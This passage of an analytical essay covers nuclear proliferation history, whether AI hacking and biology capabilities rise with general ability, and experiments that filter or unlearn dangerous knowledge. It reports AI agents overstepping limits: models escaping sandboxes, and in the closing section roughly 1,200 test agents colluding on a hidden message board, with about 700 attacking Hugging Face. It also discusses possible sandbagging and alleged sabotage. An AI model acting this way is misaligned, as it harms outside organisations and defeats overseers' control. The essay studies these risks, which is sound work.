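| Power reactor operating or under construction | 0.51% a year | 0.20% a year |

The percentages in the second row represent only about four new weapons programmes in one group and eleven in the other. One of the four was Iran's, which began while work on its power reactor had stopped. Countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial. After Miller controlled for that, countries with an energy programme had 40% higher odds of starting a weapons programme, but the difference was far from statistically significant. Countries with basic industrial capacity had about seven times the odds of those without it.

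Of the 17 countries that pursued a bomb after 1954, seven got one. Four of the nine with a nuclear energy programme succeeded (44%), as did three of the eight without one (38%), which is practically the same rate. If we count North Korea as having an energy programme, which is debatable, the rates become 50% and about 29%. With so few cases, Miller can rule out a very strong link between nuclear energy and weapons but not a moderate one.

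The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. More than twenty of the countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements about nuclear power but never started building a power reactor, so Fuhrmann and Miller were partly measuring different things. Nuclear training and equipment probably make a bomb easier to build, as Miller accepts, but a large power industry probably brings political complications that offset this.

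### Why most states stopped short

Miller's main explanation is that a civilian energy programme makes a secret weapons programme harder to hide and more likely to bring sanctions. Foreign suppliers and inspectors visit the reactors, and intelligence agencies know where to look. Miller examined 60 declassified American assessments of countries that were seeking weapons. The assessments underestimated progress in about 15% of cases where the country had an energy programme, against 52% where it did not. They also overestimated progress more often where there was an energy programme, so the Americans were not really better informed about those countries, but they were less likely to miss a threat. Countries seeking a bomb faced American sanctions in 29% of years if they had an energy programme, compared with 9% if they did not.

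When Sweden planned its nuclear programme in the late 1940s, its main aim was energy. Officials described the plutonium that would make weapons possible as "a side effect", but they clearly wanted it, so in practice it was a second goal. By the 1960s, Sweden depended on American materials for its reactors, and the United States would not accept the use of those materials for weapons. The cheapest type of reactor would have increased this dependence. Sweden eventually gave up the idea of a bomb, partly because of this dependence.

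Taiwan and South Korea started weapons programmes first and energy programmes shortly afterwards. Most of the Taiwanese officials at a 1977 meeting said they had to accept American demands because nuclear power would soon supply half the island's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea faced similar threats, and both abandoned their weapons programmes in the late 1970s.

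Fuel supplies only partly explain this restraint, since both countries also relied on American protection. Alliances are probably the other main reason, because a state that trusts a nuclear-armed ally has less need of its own bomb. Fuhrmann found some support for this, although the result depended on which list of weapons programmes he used. Japan has an American security guarantee, strong public opposition to nuclear weapons and a nuclear industry that fears losing its imports. Miller admits that these causes are hard to separate.

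The Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most states promised to accept inspections and not to acquire nuclear weapons, may also have helped. According to Fuhrmann, no state had acquired a bomb while it was a member. But many of the countries that joined didn't want a bomb anyway, so it is hard to say how much difference the treaty made.

Some governments got around these restraints. France designed its early power reactors so that they could also make plutonium for weapons, and it tested its first bomb in 1960, before the United States took a hard line on proliferation. India, Pakistan and South Africa used energy programmes to justify plants that later supplied material for their weapons. Israel and North Korea built their weapons without a working nuclear power industry.

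Restraint also came partly from people expecting the worst. From 1946 onwards, American officials feared that reactors would spread the bomb, so they insisted on inspections and control over fuel. Miller calls this fear a partly self-defeating prophecy. If suppliers had sold the same equipment without conditions, the link between energy and weapons might have been much stronger.

The possibility of the bomb was a by-product of physics, and probably an unavoidable one once several laboratories were firing neutrons at uranium. The bomb itself was not a by-product, because someone had to decide to pay for the fissile material, which Germany and Japan never did on anything like the necessary scale. That decision is much smaller now than it was in 1942 for a country with a modern enrichment industry, because the most expensive part may already exist for other reasons. Even so, most of the countries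 that could have built a bomb have decided against it.

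## Whether dangerous abilities rise with general ability in AI models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at hacking. The company offered it only to selected organisations, so that they could secure important software. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model in these skills, which "emerged as a downstream consequence" of its general progress in programming, reasoning and working independently. They add that the same progress made it better at repairing software.

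If they are right, we might expect other dangerous abilities to have grown at the same time, because better reasoning should help with biology too. Anthropic tested both and got quite different results.

### Tests of hacking

Anthropic used its Opus 4.6 model to find flaws in Firefox 147, which Mozilla fixed in version 148. Anthropic then measured how often models could turn those flaws into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while the newer Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes a version of the test with 250 attempts. If the 181 successes came from that version, the model succeeded about 72% of the time.

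The test was easier than attacking a real browser because it left out the sandbox (a barrier that confines a program) and some other defences. Almost all the successful attempts also relied on the same two flaws. Mythos Preview still beat the earlier models when Anthropic removed those two, but it could exploit only four flaws in total, compared with one for Opus 4.6. The jump from 2 to 181 therefore probably exaggerates the difference in skill.

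A second test covered about 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic ran each model once from roughly 7,000 starting points and graded the worst failure it caused, from level 1 (a basic crash) to level 5 (full control of the program). Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher. None of the earlier models reached level 5, but Mythos Preview did so on ten separate, fully patched targets, which is only about one per 700 starting points.

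Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran its own tests of Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI had also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to capture the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

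### Was the leap overstated?

Some sceptics thought that Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's hacking ability, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on several tests. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, combines about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

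The sceptics were partly right. Some of the comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum. The version Anthropic gave to its partners was stronger. It completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, although AISI had first reported that Mythos Preview could not do this.

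The gap between models was clearer on harder tests. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes two that academic researchers developed. One contains 41 flaws, all since fixed, in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview used 21 of them to run its own code, and no other model did this with any of them under the same conditions. The other test has 898 flaws. Mythos Preview succeeded with 157 in the time allowed, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6.

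Both tests give the model a known flaw to exploit. Epoch AI found much weaker evidence of a leap in models' ability to find flaws. In May 2026, the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 262% above its 2025 level, but Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million of free use, so they were also searching much harder. Some small, openly available models could also recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

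General ability alone doesn't easily explain a large jump in only one of two such closely related skills, though models may have had less room to improve at finding flaws because they were already good at it.

Hacking ability has kept rising since April, though more gradually. Epoch AI gives scores of 16.6% for Opus 4.8, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, on a test of complete simulated attacks. Anthropic reported in September that Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across its internal tests. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the November model is better at finding flaws and also less inclined to break out of its sandbox, which is a change in propensity rather than ability. The trend is not limited to Anthropic, since OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra at its "Critical" level.

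### Biology over the same months

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic scientific training make a known weapon, and the second if it can help more expert teams make a new one that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic concluded in its April system card that Mythos Preview had not crossed the second threshold, and that for known weapons its profile was "effectively similar" to that of earlier models. But this was a judgement about overall risk, and the same passage describes the model as more capable than its predecessors.

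In one trial, Anthropic gave biologists with PhDs but no weapons background 16 hours to write a complete laboratory procedure for producing a virus by a published method. Graders checked 18 points, and a mistake on any of them would ruin the procedure.

| Who wrote the procedure | Number of procedures | Average ruinous mistakes, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
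| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists who used Mythos Preview made about a third fewer of these mistakes than those who used Opus 4.6, but nobody produced a complete procedure. The groups were small. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, which may be why it did better than the group with the newer Opus 4.6.

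Other biology results were mixed. Mythos Preview scored 57% on virology questions that include images, against 48% for Opus 4.6 and an average of 22% for human experts. Its average performance on a task in designing genetic sequences was in the top quarter of 57 human specialists. But it did worse than Opus 4.6 on a test of getting past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Anthropic also asked more than a dozen experts to probe the model. The typical expert thought it would save meaningful time, but no expert gave it the highest rating, and several complained that it tended to propose overcomplicated plans and did not challenge bad assumptions.

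Newer models have improved further. Anthropic again judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the second threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that the model without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from a later trial of teams using Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5, but no team's report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz calls this a modest improvement, and he is not convinced that such trials would catch a sudden change in advance.

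### Why hacking leapt and biology did not

A year earlier, biology had looked like a more pressing danger than hacking. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) tested 18 models and found that none had crossed its early-warning line for hacking, but it could not rule out that most had crossed the line for biology and chemistry. Hacking seems to have become the more pressing danger within about nine months, although the two lines are not directly comparable.

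One likely reason is that hacking is a kind of software work, and AI companies work very hard to make their models good at software. A computer can also check within seconds whether an exploit works, so a model can make hundreds of attempts. Checking a biological procedure can take weeks in a laboratory, and it often depends on practical skills that nobody has written down. Some developers may also have deliberately limited their models' ability in biology by leaving certain material out of the training data.

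The length of a task probably matters as well, because steady improvement can look like a leap when a test counts only complete successes. Suppose an exploit takes 20 steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes about 1% of its attempts. At 95% a step it finishes 36%, and at 98% it finishes 67%. AISI's results fit this pattern, since the average number of steps completed rose only from 16 to 22 while complete captures went from none to three in ten.

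The same calculation applies to the biology trial. A group that makes an average of 6.6 mistakes on 18 points gets each point right about 63% of the time. If mistakes on different points were independent, only 0.03% of its procedures would have no mistakes. With an average of 4.3 mistakes, 0.7% would have none, which is 27 times higher but still far too small to notice in a group of twelve. The average would have to fall to about 0.7 before half of the procedures had no mistakes.

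Real mistakes are not independent, and producing a virus takes much more than a correct written procedure. Still, AI models' ability in biology may be developing as their hacking ability did, but be at an earlier stage. If so, the lack of a leap in April is not strong evidence that general ability contributes little to biological danger.

### Comparing many models

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the shared element a general factor. Language models show a similar pattern. In Shanghai AI Lab's results, the correlation between scores on graduate-level science questions and on a broad knowledge exam is 0.96, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. But the correlation between scores on mathematics and on tasks that require a model to act as an assistant is only 0.42. For example, Alibaba's QwQ-32B scored 93% on the mathematics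 test and 8.5% on the assistant tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 77% and 53%.

Most dangerous tasks require a model to carry out a long series of actions, and being good at exams may not be enough for that.

Epoch AI's general capabilities index uses all the available benchmark results to estimate an ability score for each model and a difficulty score for each benchmark, so it can compare models that were not tested on the same benchmarks. Anthropic built its own version with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. It found that its models had recently been improving between 1.9 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on the date it used to separate the two periods. General ability therefore seems to have jumped at about the same time as hacking ability, as Carlini and colleagues' explanation requires. The size of the jump is very uncertain, because few of the benchmarks were hard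 enough to measure Mythos Preview well.

Mythos 5, the next model, also fits this explanation. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, judged it roughly on trend in general capability, and Anthropic found it only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. In November, METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable. Mythos 5.2 is also better than its predecessor at finding flaws, so general and dangerous abilities have at least moved in the same direction. But these are only a few models from one company, and the evaluators did not measure every model in the same way.

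In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues extracted a general factor from the benchmark scores of the chat models of the time. Models that scored higher on this factor also did much better on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Choosing the right answer from a list is much easier than carrying out an attack, and today's models are far more capable, but the study is still decent evidence that hazardous knowledge usually comes with other knowledge.

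### Why correlation cannot settle the question

A simple model shows what these correlations leave open:

H = aG + bS + error

We can write a model's score H on a test of some dangerous ability as H = aG + bS + error, where G is the model's general ability and S is the amount of training it received specific to that domain. The numbers a and b are how much H rises when G or S, respectively, rises by one unit, and the error covers everything else. If dangerous abilities are a by-product of general ability, a is large. If they exist mainly because developers build them, b is large and a is small.

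Suppose a model's hacking ability, H, equals aG + bS, where G is its general ability and S is its special training in hacking. A company releases four models in which G and S both rise from 1 to 2, 3 and 4, while H rises from 2 to 4, 6 and 8. These scores fit perfectly if a is 2 and b is 0, which would make hacking a pure by-product of general ability. They fit equally well if a is 0 and b is 2, which would make it purely a result of special training, or if both are 1. Testing more models in which G and S rise together would not show which explanation is right.

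A researcher who ignores S and plots H against G will find a slope of about a + bk, where k is how much S typically rises when G rises by one unit. In the example k is 1, so the slope is 2 in all three cases. Hacking and general ability can therefore be almost perfectly correlated even if general ability has no effect on hacking.

Companies often raise G and S nearly in step. A company with more money and computing power can spend more on both general training and security training, and it has more reason to do security work when its models are already good at programming. If the correlation between G and S is r, the variance of the estimate of a is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. For r = 0.95 that factor is about 10, so a study would need roughly ten times as many models for the same precision. Researchers would also need data on S, which companies rarely publish.

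G depends on the choice of benchmarks, and Anthropic notes that a different reasonable choice could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. If many of the benchmarks test programming, G already measures many of the skills that hacking requires, and some of its correlation with hacking ability comes from that overlap.

Comparisons between models are more informative when one quantity changes and the other stays about the same. For example, GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote exploits more successfully than GPT-5.5, which suggests that b is greater than zero, unless fewer refusals explain the whole gain.

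To estimate *a*, we would want the opposite case, a model with high general ability and no security training. Claude Opus 5 is fairly close. Anthropic describes it as "not specifically trained for cyber tasks" and attributes any hacking skill to general gains. Anthropic also says that Opus 5 is comparable to Mythos 5 at AI research. But in Anthropic's September results, Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all the hacking tests it reported. If only general ability mattered, models of similar general ability should be about equally good at hacking.

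The comparison is loose because AI research is only one part of general ability and Mythos 5.1 may be better than Mythos 5 overall. It is also evidence about b only if Mythos 5.1 received more security training than Opus 5. Still, it is some evidence against the view that hacking skill depends on general ability alone.

### What counts as training for hacking

Anthropic in effect said that S was zero, or close to it, for Mythos Preview. There is no particular reason to think this is false, but whether it is true depends on what counts as training specific to hacking.

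To fix a program that crashes, a model must reproduce the crash, work out which line causes it, and understand what the program does to the computer's memory at that moment. Someone planning an attack would begin in much the same way. A model that has done this exercise a million times has practiced part of hacking extensively, even if its developers never chose a task with hacking in mind. The model will also have read a lot of public writing about old security flaws before its first exercise.

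The word "explicitly" also allows for intermediate cases. Anthropic could say that it had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to write exploits even if it had given the model the kind of defensive training it gave Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The statement is therefore good evidence that a developer can make a model very good at hacking without intending to, but weak evidence that general intelligence leads to hacking ability, because programming is so close to hacking. A model that had become equally good at law, medicine and physics with hardly any training in programming might be poor at hacking.

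A similar statement about biology would be more informative. Fixing software gives a model very little practice at growing a virus, so if a model trained mostly on code and mathematics became much better at planning laboratory work, general ability would be the most likely explanation. Biologists who used Mythos Preview made fewer mistakes, which points slightly in that direction. But the model's training data presumably also included a lot of biology, and Anthropic has not published how much.

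## Whether dangerous abilities can be left out of a capable model

A company can learn a lot about where a dangerous ability comes from by trying to hold it back while improving everything else. If hacking skill is inseparable from general ability, the attempt should either fail or make the model much less useful for other work. Otherwise, it should produce a model that is good at most things but poor at hacking, a looser version of Drexler's bounded services. Anthropic made at least three such attempts in 2026, two with hacking and one with AI research.

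### Reducing hacking ability in Opus 4.7

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, about a week after announcing Mythos Preview. It wanted to try new safeguards on a weaker model before offering anything like Mythos Preview to the public. Anthropic wrote in the launch announcement that during training it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's hacking abilities, meaning to reduce them more than its other abilities. The announcement does not include details of these efforts or how well they worked.

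Opus 4.7 was clearly more capable in general than Opus 4.6. It was better at programming, especially on the hardest tasks, and at financial analysis and reading detailed images. The Decoder reports that it scored 80.6% on a test of reasoning about documents, up from 57.1% for Opus 4.6. On CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws, Opus 4.7 scored 73.1%, against 83.1% for Mythos Preview.

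That ten-point gap is weak evidence, because Mythos Preview was more capable in general and would probably have scored higher anyway. A much better comparison would be with a copy of Opus 4.7 trained the same way but without the efforts to reduce hacking, which only Anthropic could make. Customers can't easily judge the effect either, because Anthropic released the model with automatic blocks on high-risk security requests. Someone who gets no help with an exploit may have run into a block rather than a missing ability. Anthropic's attempt to reduce hacking ability did no obvious damage to programming, but we don't know whether it worked.

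### Training Opus 5 without security tasks

Three months later, Anthropic took a simpler approach with Claude Opus 5 by leaving security tasks out of the training. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the launch post, which adds that Anthropic had done the same with the previous model, Opus 4.8.

That makes the two models useful to compare, because they differ a lot in general ability but apparently not in security training. Anthropic tested both alongside Mythos 5, with its safeguards switched off:

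| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox: attempts that made at least partial progress | 69% | 87% | 90% |
| Firefox: attempts that produced a working exploit | 9% | 52% | 88% |
| Open-source projects: starting points where the model caused a crash or worse | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Open-source projects: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Chrome's JavaScript engine: complete exploits in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 |
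| Simulated attacks with many stages: average success rate | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 produced 131 working Firefox exploits in 250 attempts, and Opus 4.8 produced 22. Hacking ability rose a great deal as general ability rose, while special training in hacking stayed near zero. This is some of the best public evidence that dangerous capabilities are a by-product of general intelligence.

This evidence should be discounted a little. Opus 5's training data runs to May 2026, after Mozilla had fixed the Firefox flaws, so the model may have read about some of them. The simulated attacks come from a private set that the security company Irregular built to avoid this problem, and the improvement there was much smaller. However, that test measures planning more than exploit-writing, and Anthropic used only nine of its scenarios. Opus 5's training data also included text generated by other AI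 models. If any of those models were good at hacking, some of their skill could have passed to Opus 5 even if nobody chose to train it on security tasks. Opus 5 also still had a lot of practice at programming, which overlaps with hacking.

The comparison with Mythos 5 suggests the opposite. Opus 5 was almost as good at finding flaws but clearly worse at exploiting them. Of the Firefox attempts that made at least partial progress, Opus 4.8 turned 13% into a working exploit, Opus 5 60% and Mythos 5 98%. So nearly the whole gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is in the last stage, turning partial progress into a working exploit.

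A difference in general ability doesn't explain this gap very well. Anthropic compared Opus 5 with Mythos 5 on six AI research tasks, and Opus 5 did better on three and worse on three. Opus 5's lack of security training is a natural explanation for its weakness at exploits, but not the only one. Mythos 5 belongs to a separate line of models, which may differ in size and in many other ways. Anthropic also said that it had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview, an earlier model in that line, in hacking. If that was also true of Mythos 5, the gap must have some other cause.

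The missing skill may also matter less than the table suggests. AISI tested an early version of Opus 5 on the simulated company network that Mythos Preview had been the first to capture, and Opus 5 captured it in 8 of 10 attempts. On a new network with some basic defences, it got as far as step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model, although it completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. AISI judged the two models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly secured networks once they had got inside. AISI's networks contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, and an attacker who finds a reused password can log in with it instead of developing a sophisticated exploit.

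Anthropic considered the omission insufficient. It also gave Opus 5 nearly the same blocking system as Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model at the time, because Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 on some tests. The main exception is that Opus 5 is allowed to look for flaws in source code, which programmers routinely do to make their own software safer.

Leaving out security tasks seems to have weakened Opus 5 very little. Anthropic found it substantially stronger than Opus 4.8 across the board, and on many general tests it was comparable to Fable 5 or better. The omission probably delayed the most dangerous part of hacking but didn't prevent it. In July, Opus 5 wrote working exploits far more often than any Anthropic model had at the start of the year.

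### Limiting AI research skills in Fable 5.2

Anthropic's attempt in November concerned a different danger. A model that is very good at AI research could speed up the development of its successors, perhaps faster than people can make them safe. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) quotes the company's explanation. The model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 is better in general than earlier ones, but Anthropic took steps during training to limit the research skills that could most directly accelerate AI development. These include improving the design of language models and optimising kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on AI chips. In these areas, the model performs "at about the level of Opus 5.5".

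The new models' other abilities kept improving. Anthropic writes that before release, the models solved two open problems in black hole physics, designed three working electronic devices from scratch and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that they also became much better at controlling robots, including on tasks Anthropic had never explicitly trained them to do.

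If Anthropic's account is right, training improved robotics without anyone targeting every task, while an intervention in the same training process kept kernel work about where it was. Anthropic says the intervention did not affect ordinary programming, hardware development or traditional machine-learning research. That would be surprisingly precise, since kernel work is itself a kind of programming.

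It is hard to tell how much of the plateau the intervention caused. According to Mowshowitz, some benchmarks show hardly any improvement over Opus 5.5, and Opus 5.5 is still ahead on two tests of professional work, so a skill could have stayed level without the intervention. But kernel skill had been rising in earlier models, so a sudden stop would be a little odd without it. On the hard version of a kernel task in the Opus 5 system card, Opus 4.7 made a program 372 times faster, Mythos 5 made it 431 times faster and Opus 5 made it 449 times faster.

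Breunig points to some outside evidence, a benchmark of AI development on which Fable 5.2 does worse than GLM-5.3, a Chinese model. But Fable 5.2 passes requests on a few AI-development topics to the older Opus 5, which could explain part of the low score. Breunig is more sceptical of users who accuse the model of secretly sabotaging their machine-learning projects. Their evidence is mostly screenshots, and models that make many decisions without asking can ruin an experiment by accident.

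A low score also can't show whether a model is unable to do something or has learned not to try very hard. This problem affects Opus 4.7 as well. Training that makes a model reluctant to do a certain kind of work may leave its ability to do that work almost intact.

Even if the limit worked as intended, it would be high. Anthropic treats a 300-fold speed-up on the kernel task as equivalent to about 40 hours of skilled human effort, and Opus 5 had already gone well past that. Ordinary programming also speeds up AI research, and Anthropic deliberately did not limit it. This made commercial sense, but it means the limit covers only some of the ways the model could help build its successors.

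### Experiments with matched models

To measure the effect of removing an ability, researchers need two models that are identical except for the removal. Training a second copy of a leading model would be extremely expensive, so most careful studies use small models.

Early experiments tried to remove knowledge from finished models, which researchers call unlearning. In *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), Nathaniel Li, Alexander Pan and colleagues published 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They chose questions that would indicate whether a model has hazardous knowledge without being very dangerous themselves. They also developed an unlearning method that disrupts the model's internal activity when it reads hazardous text and keeps that activity almost the same when it reads anything else.

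Guessing scores 25% on questions with four options, so the effect of unlearning can be measured by how much of its advantage over guessing a model loses. After unlearning, a model with 7 billion weights lost more than four-fifths of this advantage on both the biology and the hacking questions, but only about 3% on a broad exam of general knowledge. However, it got much worse at that exam's sections on virology and computer security. Researchers have since restored removed abilities in many models, usually with far less effort after unlearning than when the material had been filtered out of the training data from the start.

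In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested filtering dangerous biology out of training data. They flagged documents that contained certain technical terms, then used a small classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, to choose which of those to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training. They trained several models from scratch, some on the filtered data and some on all the data, and compared them. They also set aside questions that a model could answer by spotting the odd one out, because a model can do quite well on a multiple-choice test without knowledge of the subject.

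Yanda Chen, Mycal Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic tried something similar, filtering information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), they report that this lowered accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%, while general scores hardly changed. Filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, but that advantage was less than nine percentage points to begin with, so the experiment provides little evidence about models that know the subject well.

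Filters that drop whole documents also discard harmless text. A filter aimed at medicine, for example, might drop a history of a hospital that has two paragraphs about treatments and fifty about everything else. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Neil Rathi and Alec Radford instead removed individual tokens (words or pieces of words), using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. This reduced medical ability as much as document filtering did, with less harm to other abilities.

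All filters miss some of what they are meant to remove. Suppose a company trains a model on 10 trillion tokens, and one in 10,000 of them concerns a dangerous subject. If the filter catches 99% of these, 10 million tokens remain, about as much text as a hundred books. Larger models also learn more from each example, so the remaining text may matter more as models grow.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), by Igor Shilov, Alex Cloud and colleagues, describes a way round this. The researchers reserve some of a model's weights for the unwanted subject. When the model trains on text labelled as being about that subject, the algorithm adjusts only those weights, and after training the researchers set them to zero. Text on the subject that the labelling missed can adjust any weight, but much of what the model learns from it still seems to end up in the reserved ones, presumably because they already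 handle that subject. In principle, a company could keep the complete model for trusted laboratories and give everyone else the version with the reserved weights set to zero.

Leaving data out also works for models that don't use human language. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2025), by Garyk Brixi, Matthew Durrant and colleagues, describes a model trained on DNA from every major branch of life. The developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which are organisms such as animals, plants and fungi.

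| Experiment | Size of model | What the researchers removed | What the model lost | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 7 billion weights | Hazardous biology and hacking, after training | Biology score fell from 64% to 31%, hacking from 44% to 28% | General exam score fell from 58% to 57% |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Documents about dangerous biology | Most of the measured knowledge, leaving scores close to guessing | No measurable loss in unrelated subjects |
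| Rathi and Radford | 61 million to 1.8 billion | Medical words and phrases | The largest filtered model needed about 7,000 times the computation to learn medicine equally well | Most ability in other subjects, including biology |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology learned from Wikipedia | More biology than filtering removed for the same loss elsewhere | Other subjects, learned slightly more slowly |
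| Brixi and colleagues | 7 billion and 40 billion | Genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Almost all ability to predict the effects of mutations in human viruses | Strong predictions for human genes and bacterial genomes |

These results are hard to reconcile with a strong claim that dangerous abilities can't be separated from general ability. In every case, the models lost much of the target knowledge and little of the rest. Rathi and Radford also found that filtering became more effective as their models got bigger. If general ability let a model fill in the filtered knowledge, we would expect filtering to become less effective.

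But their largest model is tiny by current standards, and it could not reason through a problem for hours as the leading models do. Most of these experiments also tested what models know, which is easier to remove than what they can work out. Filtering can also remove useful abilities. Evo 2 is presumably less useful for designing gene therapy viruses than it would have been if it had been trained on the excluded genomes. Filtering can remove a dangerous subject while preserving general ability, but the beneficial uses of that knowledge are lost along with the dangerous ones.

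### Facts and skills

Hacking ability rose even though Anthropic left out security training. When O'Brien and colleagues left documents about dangerous biology out of the training data, the model mostly lacked that knowledge. The results probably differ because biology depends much more than hacking does on facts that a model can't work out for itself.

Burke and Wills could not have quickly reasoned their way to a safe method of preparing nardoo, and much of biology is just as hard to work out by reasoning. Researchers learn by experiment which strains grow under which conditions, and a model that has never been given the results can only guess.

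Finding flaws in software is different because most of the relevant facts are in the software itself, so a company can't withhold them from a model that has the code. The model needs skill at following what the program does, and removing that skill would make it a poor programmer. Writing exploits seems to be a partial exception. It depends on specialised techniques and probably benefits from practice, which may be why Opus 5 was much further behind Mythos 5 at writing exploits than at finding flaws.

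Fast feedback also makes withheld facts easier to replace. Suppose a task depends on five facts, and the model can narrow each one down to four possibilities. If it has to guess all five in a single attempt, its chance of success is 1 in 1,024. If it can test each fact separately, it needs at most three tests per fact, or 15 in total, because ruling out three possibilities leaves only the fourth. Fifteen tests take two and a half minutes if each involves running a program for ten seconds, but they take about seven months and require a laboratory if each is a two-week experiment.

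Models can sometimes infer a fact that their training data never states. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Johannes Treutlein, Dami Choi and colleagues trained language models on the distances between known cities and one identified only by a code number. The models could then identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it. Smaller models were less reliable at this. Paris is easy to locate from a few distances, though, whereas a field like medicine contains thousands of facts that don't follow from one another. This may be why Rathi and Radford's filtering worked so well, and why it could fail for a single fact that a model can infer from many harmless documents.

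O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information when it was in a document they were given. Most of the material that a filter removes was already public, so an agent with a web browser may be able to find it again. Filtering probably does little to stop an expert, who would know what to search for. It may do more to stop a beginner, who is more likely to depend on what the model already knows. Searches also leave a record that a company can monitor.

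Filtering is therefore most useful against inexperienced people whose plans depend on obscure facts and slow experiments. Many biological weapons depend on these more than hacking does. That is fortunate in a way, because a biological attack could kill far more people than most computer break-ins could.

AI research is closer to hacking, because most of the relevant papers are public, a computer can check within minutes whether a kernel runs faster, and the work draws on ordinary programming and mathematics. If the distinction between facts and skills is right, the skills that Anthropic limited in Fable 5.2 will tend to come back as its models improve at everything else, and the company will have to limit them again in each new model.

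## Whether AI agents use dangerous means for ordinary tasks

A model that can write exploits might use that skill only when asked, or it might also use it unasked to complete a task, as the theory of instrumental convergence suggests. For years, the debate relied mostly on thought experiments such as Omohundro's chess robot. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all disclosed that agents had targeted real organisations while trying to complete a test.

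### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each task was to get a piece of secret text by using a given flaw in a program. According to the instructions, other approaches would fail. But the test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into through the given flaw, so many agents probably had a task they couldn't honestly complete.

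OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found one another on an improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

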